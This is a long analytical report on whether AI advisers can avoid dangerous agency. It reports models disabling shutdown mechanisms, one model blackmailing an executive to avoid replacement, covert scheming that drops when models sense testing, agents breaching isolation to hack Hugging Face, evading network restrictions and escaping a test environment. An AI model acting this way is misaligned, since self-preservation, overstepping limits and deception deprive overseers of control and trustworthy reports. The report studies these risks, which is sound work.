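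By 2025, developers were selling AI agents, and Carlsmith thought these agents already met many of the conditions on agency and motivation. He still expected that people could get a lot of useful intellectual work from AI that lacks the dangerous kind of agency. Such an AI might not follow plans coherently, might have little information about its own situation, or might have goals that cover only the next few minutes.

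MIRI sees much less room to separate useful capabilities from dangerous ones. It holds that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, because the world keeps disrupting plans and only a system that keeps returning to its target will finish. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that responds to every obstacle with a new plan to win. ChatGPT seemed to lack goals and was also bad at long tasks, such as writing a series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing, and MIRI thinks the two are related. On this account, an assistant that can act unsupervised for long periods (item 8) also has agentic planning and part of persistence.

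That argument applies strongly to an assistant that runs a week of experiments alone, but only weakly to one that answers questions while a person works. The two cases may still be connected, because the time-horizon figures raise the possibility that current methods make models reliable at short tasks only by making them capable of long ones.

### An agent that doesn't mind being switched off

Even an agent that pursues goals for days might have no motive to resist correction if its developers could give it the right preferences. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between possible futures in which they run for the same length of time.

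Suppose an agent processes invoices. It will process 200 if its operators switch it off at noon and 1,000 if they leave it on until evening. Each is equally likely, so it expects to process 600. It could also sabotage the off switch, which would cut the chance of a noon shutdown to 10% but take time in which it could have processed 50 invoices. It would then expect to process 0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 950 = 870. An agent that simply maximised the expected number would sabotage the switch.

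Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length. If the run ends at noon, sabotaging the switch gives 150 invoices instead of 200. If it ends in the evening, sabotage gives 950 instead of 1,000. Sabotage is worse in both cases, so the agent leaves the switch alone. It still works hard because it prefers 1,000 invoices to 950.

Thornley proves that an agent with such preferences, if it meets some further conditions, will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for any given length of time. If developers could build such an agent, it could be useful without having a motive to resist shutdown. But the proof covers only agents that already have these preferences, and developers would still need to produce them reliably through training.

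### Does extinction require new ideas?

An AI could have everything on Carlsmith's list and still be unable to wipe out humanity if doing so required ideas no person has ever had. Safety researchers argued in 2026 about whether it does require such ideas, and whether current models could come up with them.

Those who doubt the models point to mathematics. They say that specialists with the right background can usually follow a model's proof at once, whereas experts may spend weeks in confusion before they learn the new way of thinking behind a great mathematician's work. To them, this suggests that the model has combined existing ideas cleverly, and they suspect that training gives a model the shallowest ability that fits the data. One of them proposed a test in which developers would train a model on text with everything about general relativity removed, then give it a single textbook on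 the subject and research problems that a competent graduate student could help with. The proposer expects the model to help little with the difficult part, which is finding the right way to set up the problem.

Even if the doubters are right about current models, they still need to show that causing human extinction would take new ideas. Some think it obviously would, because an AI fighting all of humanity would need new technology or superhuman persuasion, and both depend on new ideas. Others reply that an AI might accomplish a lot with old ideas. Chatbots have already formed strong attachments with users and changed what those users want, and a developer could train one to do this with a hidden aim. The need for invention also depends on how much control people give an AI. An AI that already ran the weapons, factories and laboratories of several countries would need very little ingenuity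 to kill everyone, while one confined to a single disconnected computer would need an astonishing amount.

The doubters answer that a chatbot with a hidden aim might persuade thousands of people to do it favours, but would then have to combine those favours over months towards a single end without anyone noticing. They think current models can't keep such a long strategy on course. Without that ability, an AI might create a huge cult or cause a terrible disaster, but the survivors would then turn against AI. Others think the ability is already appearing, because OpenAI's claimed result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, required thousands of agents to stay on track together. However, staying on track is easier in mathematics, where a computer can detect errors in a proof, than in a political plot, which can go wrong for months without any clear sign.

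Sienicki and Sienicki separate the questions similarly. Even an unprecedented global disaster leaves scattered populations in very different circumstances, so an argument for extinction also has to explain why none of them would survive and adapt. They add that humanity could permanently lose control without a disaster, by handing over decisions one by one until it could no longer take them back.

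The dispute matters much less for catastrophe in this report's sense, since even the doubters accept that current methods might lead to a disaster on that scale. It matters a great deal for existential catastrophe, and this is awkward for the optimist, because the ability to produce new concepts is close to the conceptual reasoning (item 6) that the collaborator and the adviser need most. If extinction requires that ability, developers who built an excellent adviser would also have removed one of the main obstacles to extinction.

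### Why Sahil expects self-protection to come late

In *What, if not agency?*, Demski reconstructs Sahil's argument that self-protective agency will lag behind other abilities. The argument begins with a common reason for thinking that computers could be agents as people are. On this view, a person's beliefs and desires depend only on the computation in her brain. A computer could run that computation, so it could have the same beliefs and desires.

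Sahil objects that a belief or desire has to be about something, and that copying a mind onto a computer can disturb what its thoughts are about. If engineers copied a woman's mind into a computer and placed it in a simulation of her bedroom, it would be unclear whether the copy's thoughts about her bed referred to the simulated bed or the real one. The copy would also be easier to fool than the woman, because whoever ran the simulation would control what it saw.

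The problem gets worse when she thinks about her own body. Living things look after the physical material they are made of, which philosophers call their substrate. People keep themselves from overheating, and pain makes them protect an injury. The copy's impulses to look after herself would still work as they should, but they would make her try to control the temperature of a simulated body, although what could destroy her is an overheating processor.

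Sahil infers from this that AI systems will be insensitive to their own physical well-being for some time, however clever they become. He compares them to people born unable to feel pain, who, he says, know they should look after themselves but lack the drive to do it. An AI like this might describe an excellent plan for protecting itself and never properly carry it out. He accepts that models already resist shutdown in some tests, but he calls this a caricature of self-defence and predicts that it will not automatically become highly capable as other abilities improve.

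Developers could try to supply whatever drive a passive model lacks by putting ordinary agent software around it. In the abstract of a planned post on risk, Sahil argues that this does not integrate the two, and that the combined system would have gaps in what it attends to. People could use those gaps to shut it down, no matter how intelligent it was. For instance, an agent might guard its files with great skill but ignore a technician walking towards the power supply. Sahil describes early advanced AI as more like "lazy or mentally ill AI" than a slower version of the usual takeover story. He also expects an AI that is indifferent to most of the world to conflict with people less often than instrumental convergence suggests.

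He thinks the physical differences between machines and living things give people more time to deal with shutdown and autonomy, but he still warns of other dangers from AI that is only partly aligned with human values. If he is right about the order of events, assistants will for a time have nearly everything on the useful list but lack the motive and persistence that escape requires.

### Objections to the late-agency argument

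Demski agrees that copying a mind can disturb what its thoughts refer to, but he doubts that this is hard to repair, since somebody could tell the copied woman that she is now running on a computer. *Questioning Computationalism* describes the resulting dilemma. If people tell her, the simulation no longer matches the original perfectly, but if they don't, she goes on caring for the wrong body. Demski accepts this as a flaw in some arguments that minds are computations, but it hasn't persuaded him that risks from autonomous AI will come late. He is right to separate the two questions, because the dilemma is a problem for someone who wants a perfect copy, and an AI developer doesn't need one.

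Sahil and Demski have argued at length over a comparison with the film idea of downloading kung fu. Sahil predicts that someone who received the skill without the work of integrating it would suffer kung-fu seizures or disconnected movements. Demski thinks the copied woman could reorient herself with only a little work. One of his readers suggested a more direct approach, in which developers could feed an AI readings such as processor temperature and battery health and train it on goals that made those readings matter. The AI would then care about its hardware in the same functional sense that the copied woman cares about her simulated temperature.

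Demski also questions the comparison with people who feel no pain, which requires that they know they are in danger and fail to act. Wikipedia's account suggests instead that, without pain, they often don't notice an injury or infection. If that is the full explanation, their condition shows the effect of lacking information, which a developer can give an AI through a sensor. Demski doesn't know whether anyone has tested the two explanations against each other, and he finds Sahil's version plausible a priori.

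Another reader offered a simpler reason why models have usually accepted shutdown, which is that current models optimise over short spans. The theoretical arguments that a rational agent will avoid shutdown assume that it has at least one goal about how things turn out in the long run, and a model that cares only about finishing its current reply loses little by being turned off. This explanation and Sahil's both fit the models of 2025 but lead to different predictions about later ones. If short spans are the reason, resistance to shutdown should grow as models learn to do longer tasks, and the length of the tasks they can do, as measured by METR, has been increasing quickly, whereas if Sahil is right, even a model that can work for weeks will protect itself badly.

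Another objection is that people aren't perfectly integrated either. They fear death, yet few demand research into ageing. An AI could look after itself poorly by the standards of an ideal agent and still do it better than its opponents look after themselves.

MIRI's ball-on-a-hill argument is harder for Sahil to answer than any of these, because it doesn't require the AI to care about its body. An off switch is an obstacle to any AI that is trying to finish a task. Sahil could say that such an AI would still overlook threats to its hardware that it was not looking for. That would make the AI easier to catch off guard, but it would still have a reason to avoid being switched off.

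### Experiments on shutdown and deception

In 2025 several groups tested what models do when someone is about to stop or replace them. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports that GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish the problems, even when told not to interfere with it. This happened in up to 97% of runs under some conditions. The rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, including how clearly they told the model to allow the shutdown and how much they encouraged it to think about its own survival.

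Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of this experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They concluded that the models were trying to complete what they took to be their main task. When the researchers told the models explicitly that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the models stopped resisting.

The DeepMind result gives Sahil's view some support, because the models did not seem to value their own survival for its own sake, and editing a shutdown script is a crude form of self-defence when the operator can still unplug the machine. But the result fits MIRI's account at least as well, because the models treated the shutdown as an obstacle to a goal. The task was only a few arithmetic problems, so a model doesn't need a long-term goal to resist shutdown. This counts against at least the simplest form of the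 explanation from short spans.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (Lynch et al., 2025) gave models control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to achieve its aims, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. But blackmail takes more strategic awareness than editing a script, because the model had to infer what the executive feared and connect it to its own replacement.

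Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to reduce scheming, in which an AI pursues aims its developers would reject while appearing to cooperate. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) measured how often models acted covertly, for example by withholding information that mattered to the task. Anti-scheming training cut the rate for OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. Part of that improvement may not be real, because the models had also become more likely to recognise that they were being tested, and the researchers found that recognising a test made them behave better.

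The ability to conceal has already appeared in useful models, at least in a basic form, and developers can suppress it without knowing how much remains. MIRI expects early attempts at deception to be clumsy, and thinks this is why some observers dismiss them too soon. Sahil predicts that the clumsiness will last. The 2025 experiments can't settle this, because they show how well models schemed at one time, and the disagreement is about how fast models will improve.

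### Agents that went beyond their instructions

OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack, and METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

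OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. The company did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and then moved to contain them. This was not loss of control in the full sense, because people could still stop the agents once they knew what was happening.

According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a network restriction on 20 September that year and asked an outside chatbot questions, and OpenAI stopped the run. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

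The UK's AI Security Institute has compared how often two models attack targets outside their task. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, carried out an unrequested simulated attack on such targets in 29.2% of runs. The older, less capable GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and both figures come from simulations.

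In one respect, this clearly isn't the agency that Sahil expects to come late. Nothing in METR's finding suggests that the Hugging Face agents were trying to keep themselves running or to gather power for later use. Their aim concerned the test they were in, and Sahil could reasonably say that the incident fits his picture of an AI that is brilliant at its task and indifferent to everything else, including the company it attacked.

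But those agents had much of what escape requires. They had advanced hacking skill, they worked around the barriers meant to separate them, and hundreds of them cooperated on something nobody had asked for. They did this without caring about their own hardware, so the lack of integration that Sahil describes did not prevent it. His argument covers agency directed at the AI's own survival, but not an AI that breaks rules to finish a job. Such an AI can do serious harm even if it would accept shutdown without protest once someone noticed.

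Thornley's invoice agent has the same gap. It is neutral about when its operators switch it off, but that neutrality wouldn't stop it from taking over another company's computers if doing so would let it process more invoices both by noon and by evening. Developers would need some other way to make it respect limits.

This weakens the case for an early safe period more than it weakens Sahil's theory of agency. Demski's condition for the whole vision was that risks from AI acting on its own are mild or come later, and agents that exceed their scope are already such a risk. How far the condition fails depends on whether task-driven rule-breaking stays easy to stop. An agent that oversteps during a one-day test may pay no attention to the off switch because the test will be over soon. If the same agent had a month, and understood that its operators would stop it if they found out, hiding from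 them would help it reach its target. MIRI expects agents to start hiding once they are capable enough. Sahil expects them to do it badly, and evidence from the agents of 2026 doesn't yet settle which of them is right.

All of these agents acted without a person checking each step, and most could use tools that reached other computers. A live thinking assistant needs little of this autonomy or access, but it may run on the same model. An assistant built on a model like Astra would have much of the capability needed to escape, and would be safe in this respect only as long as the people running it kept it from acting alone.

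## Whether an assistant that only advises can remain one

Restricting a capable AI to giving advice is an old idea in AI safety. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the organisation that later became MIRI. Its researchers wanted to work out how to give a superintelligent AI goals that suit humanity. Karnofsky objected that they had neglected the easier option of building an AI with no goals of its own. According to *Tool AI*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, he coined the term "tool AI" for such a system.

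### An AI like a map service

Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model of an assistant that only advises. It considers possible routes, scores each one by things like distance and likely traffic, and shows the driver the best. If she dislikes the route, she can change the settings or ignore it. Deceiving her would serve no purpose, because the program isn't designed to get her to drive anywhere.

Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an agent by their instructions. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. The tool then shows the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, while the agent carries the action out. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software, and so leave the action out. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always works by scoring possible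 actions before taking any.

Some people told Karnofsky that a tool would need to collect data, which is a way of acting. He answered that a tool can work with the data it has and recommend how to collect more. People could let it collect data unsupervised one field at a time, once its recommendations in that field had proved safe. Others said that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. Karnofsky replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore the institute's theories about good goals, so it would be better to work on security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

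### The danger in finding good plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, answered a month later in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He pointed out that a program cannot check every possible plan, so it needs a clever way of searching. Finding better answers than people already have can require original research. For example, computer scientists took 15 years to prove that one position of a Rubik's Cube needs at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. An adviser that could do such work unaided would already be a very capable system, even if it could not act.

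Yudkowsky also thought Karnofsky had not explained how his tool would understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, search for plans, or explain the result. Explaining the result is hard. A chess program can recommend a pawn move, but its full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, people may have no way to check whether it would work.

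Designers might respond by scoring the AI on how well users understand its plans or how well those plans turn out. Yudkowsky gives an example, from one of Karnofsky's readers, of how this could go wrong. A man asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The AI tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, had raised a similar problem in *Tools versus agents* (2012). A real plan for a difficult goal would be a long list of steps, such as funding a certain laboratory or emailing a certain politician, and the user would have to rely on the AI's summary to understand it. If the AI rated summaries by whether people would later agree that they were good, the summary of a plan that rewired people's brains until they agreed would get a perfect rating. Armstrong concluded that writing the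 criteria for a good summary is almost the whole problem, and no easier than choosing goals for an agent.

He also noticed that an adviser's best-rated plans might keep people using the adviser, a point he developed in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). The AI is one of its owner's most useful resources, so a plan that makes good use of it will tend to beat one that doesn't. The AI doesn't have to trick anyone for this to happen. If a health minister asks an assistant with an excellent forecasting record how to manage an epidemic, the best plan may be to check every decision with the assistant. She could follow that advice for good reasons and end up unable to manage without it.

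Some readers of Armstrong's 2012 post thought he was describing an opaque superintelligence that Karnofsky had never proposed. Others identified a distinction that explains much of the disagreement. A system can score a plan by what would happen if somebody carried it out, or by what will happen after the system displays it. Google Maps scores a route by how long the drive would take. If it instead scored its recommendations by how quickly drivers arrived after reading them, it might improve its score by exaggerating the traffic on one road to keep drivers off it. This kind of deception improves the score only under the second method, but the minister's growing reliance could happen under either.

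Today's assistants partly have the second sort. Developers train them on people's ratings, which rewards an answer for its effect on the reader. One known result is sycophancy, in which a model gives users the answers they want to hear. Sycophancy is far milder than anything Armstrong imagined, but it shows that a system that only produces text can learn to produce it for its effects.

### Gwern's case that agents will win

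In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2016) argued that competition would turn tools into agents even if tools were safer. His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which limits how much a whole process can gain from speeding up one part. If a person accounts for a share h of the total time, making everything else instantaneous speeds up the process by a factor of at most 1/h. For example, if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, better software can at most double its speed, and if she accounts for a tenth, it can make the system at most ten times as fast.

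He expects people to become a source of errors as well as delay. His best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, even weaker players did well by choosing among moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. People now help mainly by preparing openings.

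Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do anything a tool can, since it can answer a question and do nothing else. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, as long as it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. Choosing actions also improves thinking. Models do better when they can choose which parts of a text to focus on, how long to compute, or which examples to learn from next. Similarly, researchers can learn more from the same number of patients if they adjust a medical trial's groups as results come in.

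However, many of these actions take place inside the computation or during training. A model that spends longer on a difficult sentence doesn't gain access to money or a long-term goal by doing so. Gwern's argument about intelligence therefore gives developers a good reason to let a live assistant think longer and run searches, but a much weaker reason to let it work unsupervised for days. *AGI isn't just a technology* adds that systems solve more problems if they can set their own subgoals, but a live assistant can set subgoals while working out a single answer.

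The economic argument also has limits, since a person's slowness matters little when the work has to wait for her decision anyway. Critics of Gwern point out that word processors and spreadsheets do nothing until somebody uses them, and that buyers never demanded versions that act on their own. But until recently nobody could build a spreadsheet that did the accounts by itself, so this history may show only that agents used to be impractical.

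### Three claims about strong tools

According to Delegation Risk Framework's *The Strong Tools Hypothesis*, people could build "strong tools", AI systems that are powerful and useful but have little agency, meaning they don't consistently pursue goals over long periods. Search engines and compilers are existing examples. Developers could build much more general strong tools only if agency doesn't have to rise with capability. In that case, they could keep agency low by leaving out memory between sessions, limiting what the system can do, and having users set its goals.

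The framework gives an agency score of about 0.25 to a coding assistant that completes lines as the programmer types, and about 0.6 to one that writes, runs and fixes code by itself. These scores are the author's judgements, not measurements. The author says both assistants can be built on similar underlying models.

The strong tools hypothesis claims only that a non-agentic system can be built. It is often confused with two other claims, that such a system could compete with agents and that it would stay non-agentic after release. Karnofsky's argument was mostly about building one, while Gwern's economic argument is about competition. Several later proposals for making powerful AI without making an agent support the three claims to different degrees.

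### Drexler's bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed replacing a single general AI with many services. Each one does a limited job with limited time and computing power, hands over the result and stops. A translation service, for example, needs to know a great deal about the world, but its job ends when it delivers the text. In his proposal, AI research could be divided in the same way, so the services could keep improving without any one system directing them.

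Dividing the work among separate services suits much of what a live assistant does. While the public-health researcher worked on her mask argument, one service could have searched her notes and another could have run the simulation. She would have had the speed, the specialist knowledge and the use of software, and given up only long unsupervised action. Memory and a model of her aims are harder to divide, because some service has to hold both and decide which others to call. The closer that service comes to running the project, the less the collection differs from an agent. Delegation Risk Framework leaves open whether parts with little agency can combine into a system with a lot.

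Nothing in the design prevents someone else from writing a program that calls the services in a loop, and Drexler doesn't claim otherwise. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him saying that he takes the importance of worries about agents as given. The post argues that anyone who can build an AI that reliably follows instructions can probably build a dangerous agent by the same methods. It doesn't count this as a special objection to tools, because the same is true of almost every approach to safe AI.

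### Scientist AI

The most detailed proposal for a strong tool is the "Scientist AI" that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. A world model would produce theories to explain data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. The system would report probabilities and have no goals. Bengio and his colleagues hoped it would help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help people do research on still more powerful AI.

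They made that argument without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) added a formal design and a theorem. The design's central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Training pushes this probability towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from certain assumptions and taking all the data into account.

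A model that learns to continue human writing may pick up human drives along with human language, so the Predictor's training data records who said what instead of presenting text to imitate. If a character in a novel says she would do anything to avoid being switched off, the data records that she said so in that novel. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computer programs are entered as facts. For any other claim, a component called the Explainer suggests reasons why somebody might have made it, always including the possibility that it is true. Users can then ask how likely a claim is to be true rather than what people would say about it.

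Training is also "consequence-invariant", meaning that it uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people read its answers. This addresses the distinction Armstrong's readers drew. The Predictor can forecast how a minister will react to a warning, but nothing in its training favoured warnings that produce a particular reaction.

Software around the Predictor releases or withholds each answer. Suppose the Predictor estimates the chance of some serious harm at one in a million if the system doesn't answer and one in ten thousand if it does. Answering makes the odds of harm about 100 times higher, a difference of 4.6 in natural logarithms. If the operators have set the limit on this difference at 3, the software withholds the answer.

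Chance could still produce a dangerous Predictor. To get harmful answers past this check, it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way over many questions. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the probability of getting such a Predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers are small, because harm on this scale takes many coordinated errors and nothing in training selects for them. This argument gives a reason to expect safety but doesn't measure it, and they haven't yet given a complete method for preparing the data.

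Some forecasts change what they predict. If an assistant says a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If the assistant says the bank is safe, the bank may survive. Either forecast could be correct, so accuracy alone isn't enough to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the surrounding software, which must follow explicit rules that people can inspect. An adviser on public matters therefore can't always avoid influencing events, though its designers can make the influence visible.

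As a live assistant, a Scientist AI would have strong specialist knowledge and better-calibrated confidence than current chatbots. Its Predictor keeps no memory between questions, but ordinary software could give it the user's notes each time. Quick answers would come straight from the neural network, while more careful ones would take longer. A Scientist AI gives up long unsupervised action, and it has trouble with some of the conceptual reasoning that an adviser needs most. If a claim may be a matter of preference, such as "red is the best colour", the data record only that someone said it, and the argument for the system's accuracy covers only claims with a definite truth value. A minister who asked whether to close the schools could get probabilities for deaths and lost learning, but she would have to weigh them against each other herself, which many people would prefer anyway.

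Nothing inside the Predictor stops someone from adding an agent loop. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues explain how a bad actor could do it by asking the Predictor what to do to reach a goal and feeding the result of each action back in. A program that considered 20 possible actions at each of 50 steps would need only 1,000 questions. Looking ahead would take far more, because 20 options at each of five steps make 3.2 million sequences. The program would therefore also need a good source of plans to test, such as an ordinary language model. Bengio and colleagues rely on guardrails, security and law to prevent such misuse.

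Some supporters intend the Predictor to work alongside agents. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an architecture in which an agent might propose installing a software patch, the Predictor would forecast the consequences, and other software would compare the forecasts with safety limits before allowing the installation. A Scientist AI might therefore be valuable even if agents dominate the market, because its main use would be to supervise them.

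### Cyborgism and co-agency

In 2023, Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous writer Janus proposed an approach they called cyborgism, which uses language models that have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained to be helpful. These models write fluently but drift from one subject to another because they aren't pursuing a goal. Developers usually treat this drift as a flaw, but Kees and Janus suggested keeping it and having a person provide the direction.

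Their main example of a suitable tool is Loom, a program that shows several possible continuations of a text as branches of a tree. The user follows one branch, cuts off others or goes back to an earlier point. A user who picks one of eight continuations 20 times has selected one path out of 8^20, more than a billion billion. Janus reported being able to steer a text anywhere this way without writing a word.

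A cyborg, in their sense, has a fast assistant with wide knowledge that is good at producing unexpected ideas. But the model doesn't try to work out what the user wants, its confidence isn't a reliable guide to the truth, and it takes a lot of practice to use. This might suit a researcher looking for new ideas, but not a minister who needs dependable advice quickly. Janus said that GPT-3 had not been a massive direct help with safety research because it was too weak, and valued it mainly as a way to learn how such models behave.

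Kees and Janus wanted the person to be the only one steering. Some readers replied that the model also steers, because each continuation already has a direction and the user can choose only among those she sees. Another reader cited Amdahl's law and guessed that cyborgism would speed up research by less than 50%.

Kees and Janus acknowledged that the line between tool and agent would not hold by itself. In their example, an engineer can improve a missile's shape or aim, but it becomes much more accurate if it can correct its own course. Each improvement of this kind makes the machine more useful and more like an agent. The record of a person's choices in Loom is also ideal data for training a program to make those choices for her. They therefore urged constant vigilance, and warned that better tools might also speed up AI research in general.

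Co-agency, the aim Demski described with his powered suit, concerns the AI's relationship with its user more than how the AI is built. A co-agent could have memory, knowledge, a detailed model of the user's aims and the initiative to interrupt her, but no separate projects of its own. One way to tell a co-agent from an agent would be to take the user away and see whether the work continues, since a co-agent would stop like an empty suit. Anyone could turn the suit into an agent by replacing its wearer with a program, most easily if the suit already had a good model of what its wearer wants.

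### Can a non-agentic system be built?

The chatbots of 2023 surprised both sides of the 2012 debate. They were more general than the tools Karnofsky described, but much less like agents than Yudkowsky's side had expected from anything so capable. One reader of *AGI isn’t just a technology* wrote that language models respond to a stimulus and then stop. Another replied that the models contained so much agency that they could control robots without further training.

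The disagreement is partly about whether the system is the chatbot or the model inside it, which other software could turn into an agent. The chatbot was already a general and useful non-agentic system, but the model still had the capabilities an agent needs.

Keeping an assistant limited to advice has become harder with stronger models, since companies now train them to finish long tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI to be more effective also makes it more driven. One example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a test that wasn't working. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 are a more serious case. A company can still limit a product built on such a model to giving advice, even though the model has learned to act.

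A Scientist AI would be a better test of the strong tools hypothesis, because its designers would have avoided that training from the start. So far its supporters have a theorem and a list of design requirements, but no trained system to compare with the best commercial models. There are good arguments that a strong tool is possible, and older chatbots show that a moderately strong one is, but nobody has demonstrated one at the level of the best models of 2026.

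### Can it compete with agents?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 as a system that only wrote replies. In 2025 it released Codex, and Anthropic released Claude Code, both of which can edit files and run commands. Karnofsky had expected tools to remain the normal form of advanced AI, but companies now sell agents as ordinary products. Gwern's economic prediction was much more accurate on this point.

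Live use can still be the better choice for some tasks. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes her half an hour, and she does the whole task herself whenever the agent fails. At the success rates OpenAI reported for tasks of that length, 23% in March 2026 and 46% in October, delegating would take her an average of 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours and 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours respectively. With a live assistant that cut the task's time by a third, she would need two hours, slightly less than delegating at the October rate. At a 70% success rate, delegating would take only 1.4 hours.

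Those numbers are illustrative and depend on her being able to recognise a failure in half an hour. If checking took an hour and a half, delegating would have taken 3.1 hours even in October, longer than doing the task alone. Live assistance should therefore last longest in work where errors are hard to find afterwards, such as choosing a research direction. OpenAI's researchers fit this pattern, since they delegate many tasks but some still describe developing ideas in conversation with Codex.

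The advantage of having people make the final choices may not last. In chess, human choices improved on the program's play for only about a decade before they began to make it worse. Players soon discovered this because a chess game has a clear winner. In politics or philosophy, people might keep control for longer because nobody can prove that the machine's judgement is better, or they might give it up early because the machine sounds better.

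People also buy assistants for reasons other than speed. A student who wants to understand economics gains little from an agent that passes the exam for him. For uses like this, an agent is no substitute for advice. This market may be large, but its revenue might not cover the cost of developing the most capable models, so assistants could keep depending on models that companies train mainly to be agents.

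### Will it stay non-agentic once released?

The record here is the least encouraging of the three. OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and according to a reader of *AGI isn’t just a technology*, somebody connected it to a command line and tried to make it autonomous within a few weeks. The model was poor at long tasks, so these early agents didn't achieve much. But the attempt took little time or skill, and the same approach worked with later models.

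Whether people can prevent an assistant from being turned into an agent depends on who holds the model. A company that runs it on its own computers can restrict customers to a chat window, limit how many questions each one asks and look for automated use. These measures make an agent loop slower and more expensive, though customers can still copy commands out of the chat by hand. If the company publishes the model, anyone who downloads it can remove the guardrail and write the loop. The same would be true of a published Predictor, however honest its training had made it.

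Some people now defend tool AI under a different definition, in which a tool is any AI that follows human instructions and doesn't impose its own views, even if it works alone for days. Codex can be a tool by this definition, though it is an agent in Karnofsky's sense. Following instructions may be a good aim, but it doesn't provide the protection Karnofsky wanted, which was for a person to see each plan before it was carried out.

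*llms as a planning overhang* raises the concern that good planning tools will make agents more dangerous once they arrive. It suggests that one possible response is to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planners, so that the first agents appear while planning tools are still weak. By 2026 it was too late for this, because companies were using the same models to give advice and to act. Someone who wants an agent no longer has to convert an adviser and can buy an agent directly. A company that sells only the advisory version would therefore add little to the supply of agents, unless its model were better at planning than those already on sale.

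## Help for people who want to cause mass harm

An assistant that only gives advice gives it to whoever asks, unless its developers prevent that. Preventing the AI from acting does little to stop malicious users, who will act on its advice themselves. Grey and Segerie point out that in such cases the system may work as its designers intended, and the danger comes from the user's intentions. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself. The more immediate danger is that AI makes planning and troubleshooting easier for people who already mean harm.

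Someone trying to make a poison would want much the same help that the public-health researcher got with her argument about masks. He would need explanations of what he doesn't understand, a warning when today's plan contradicts last week's, and patient support when a step fails and he can't tell why.

Of the numbered things an assistant needs, domain knowledge (4), reliability (5) and memory of the user's work (2) create most of this danger. Troubleshooting is not listed separately because it combines those three. Use of software (7) matters most for cyberattacks. Conceptual reasoning (6) matters much more for inventing a weapon than for copying a known one. Fast response (1) adds convenience but little ability. A model of the user's aims (3) could help with prevention, since an assistant that can work out what people want may notice when someone wants to cause mass harm.

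Long unsupervised action (8) is useful to a hacker, but the poisoner doesn't need it. Taking it away would therefore leave this route open.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than without it. Researchers have measured it most carefully in biology. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). That result didn't show whether a beginner with o3 could do anything useful in a laboratory.

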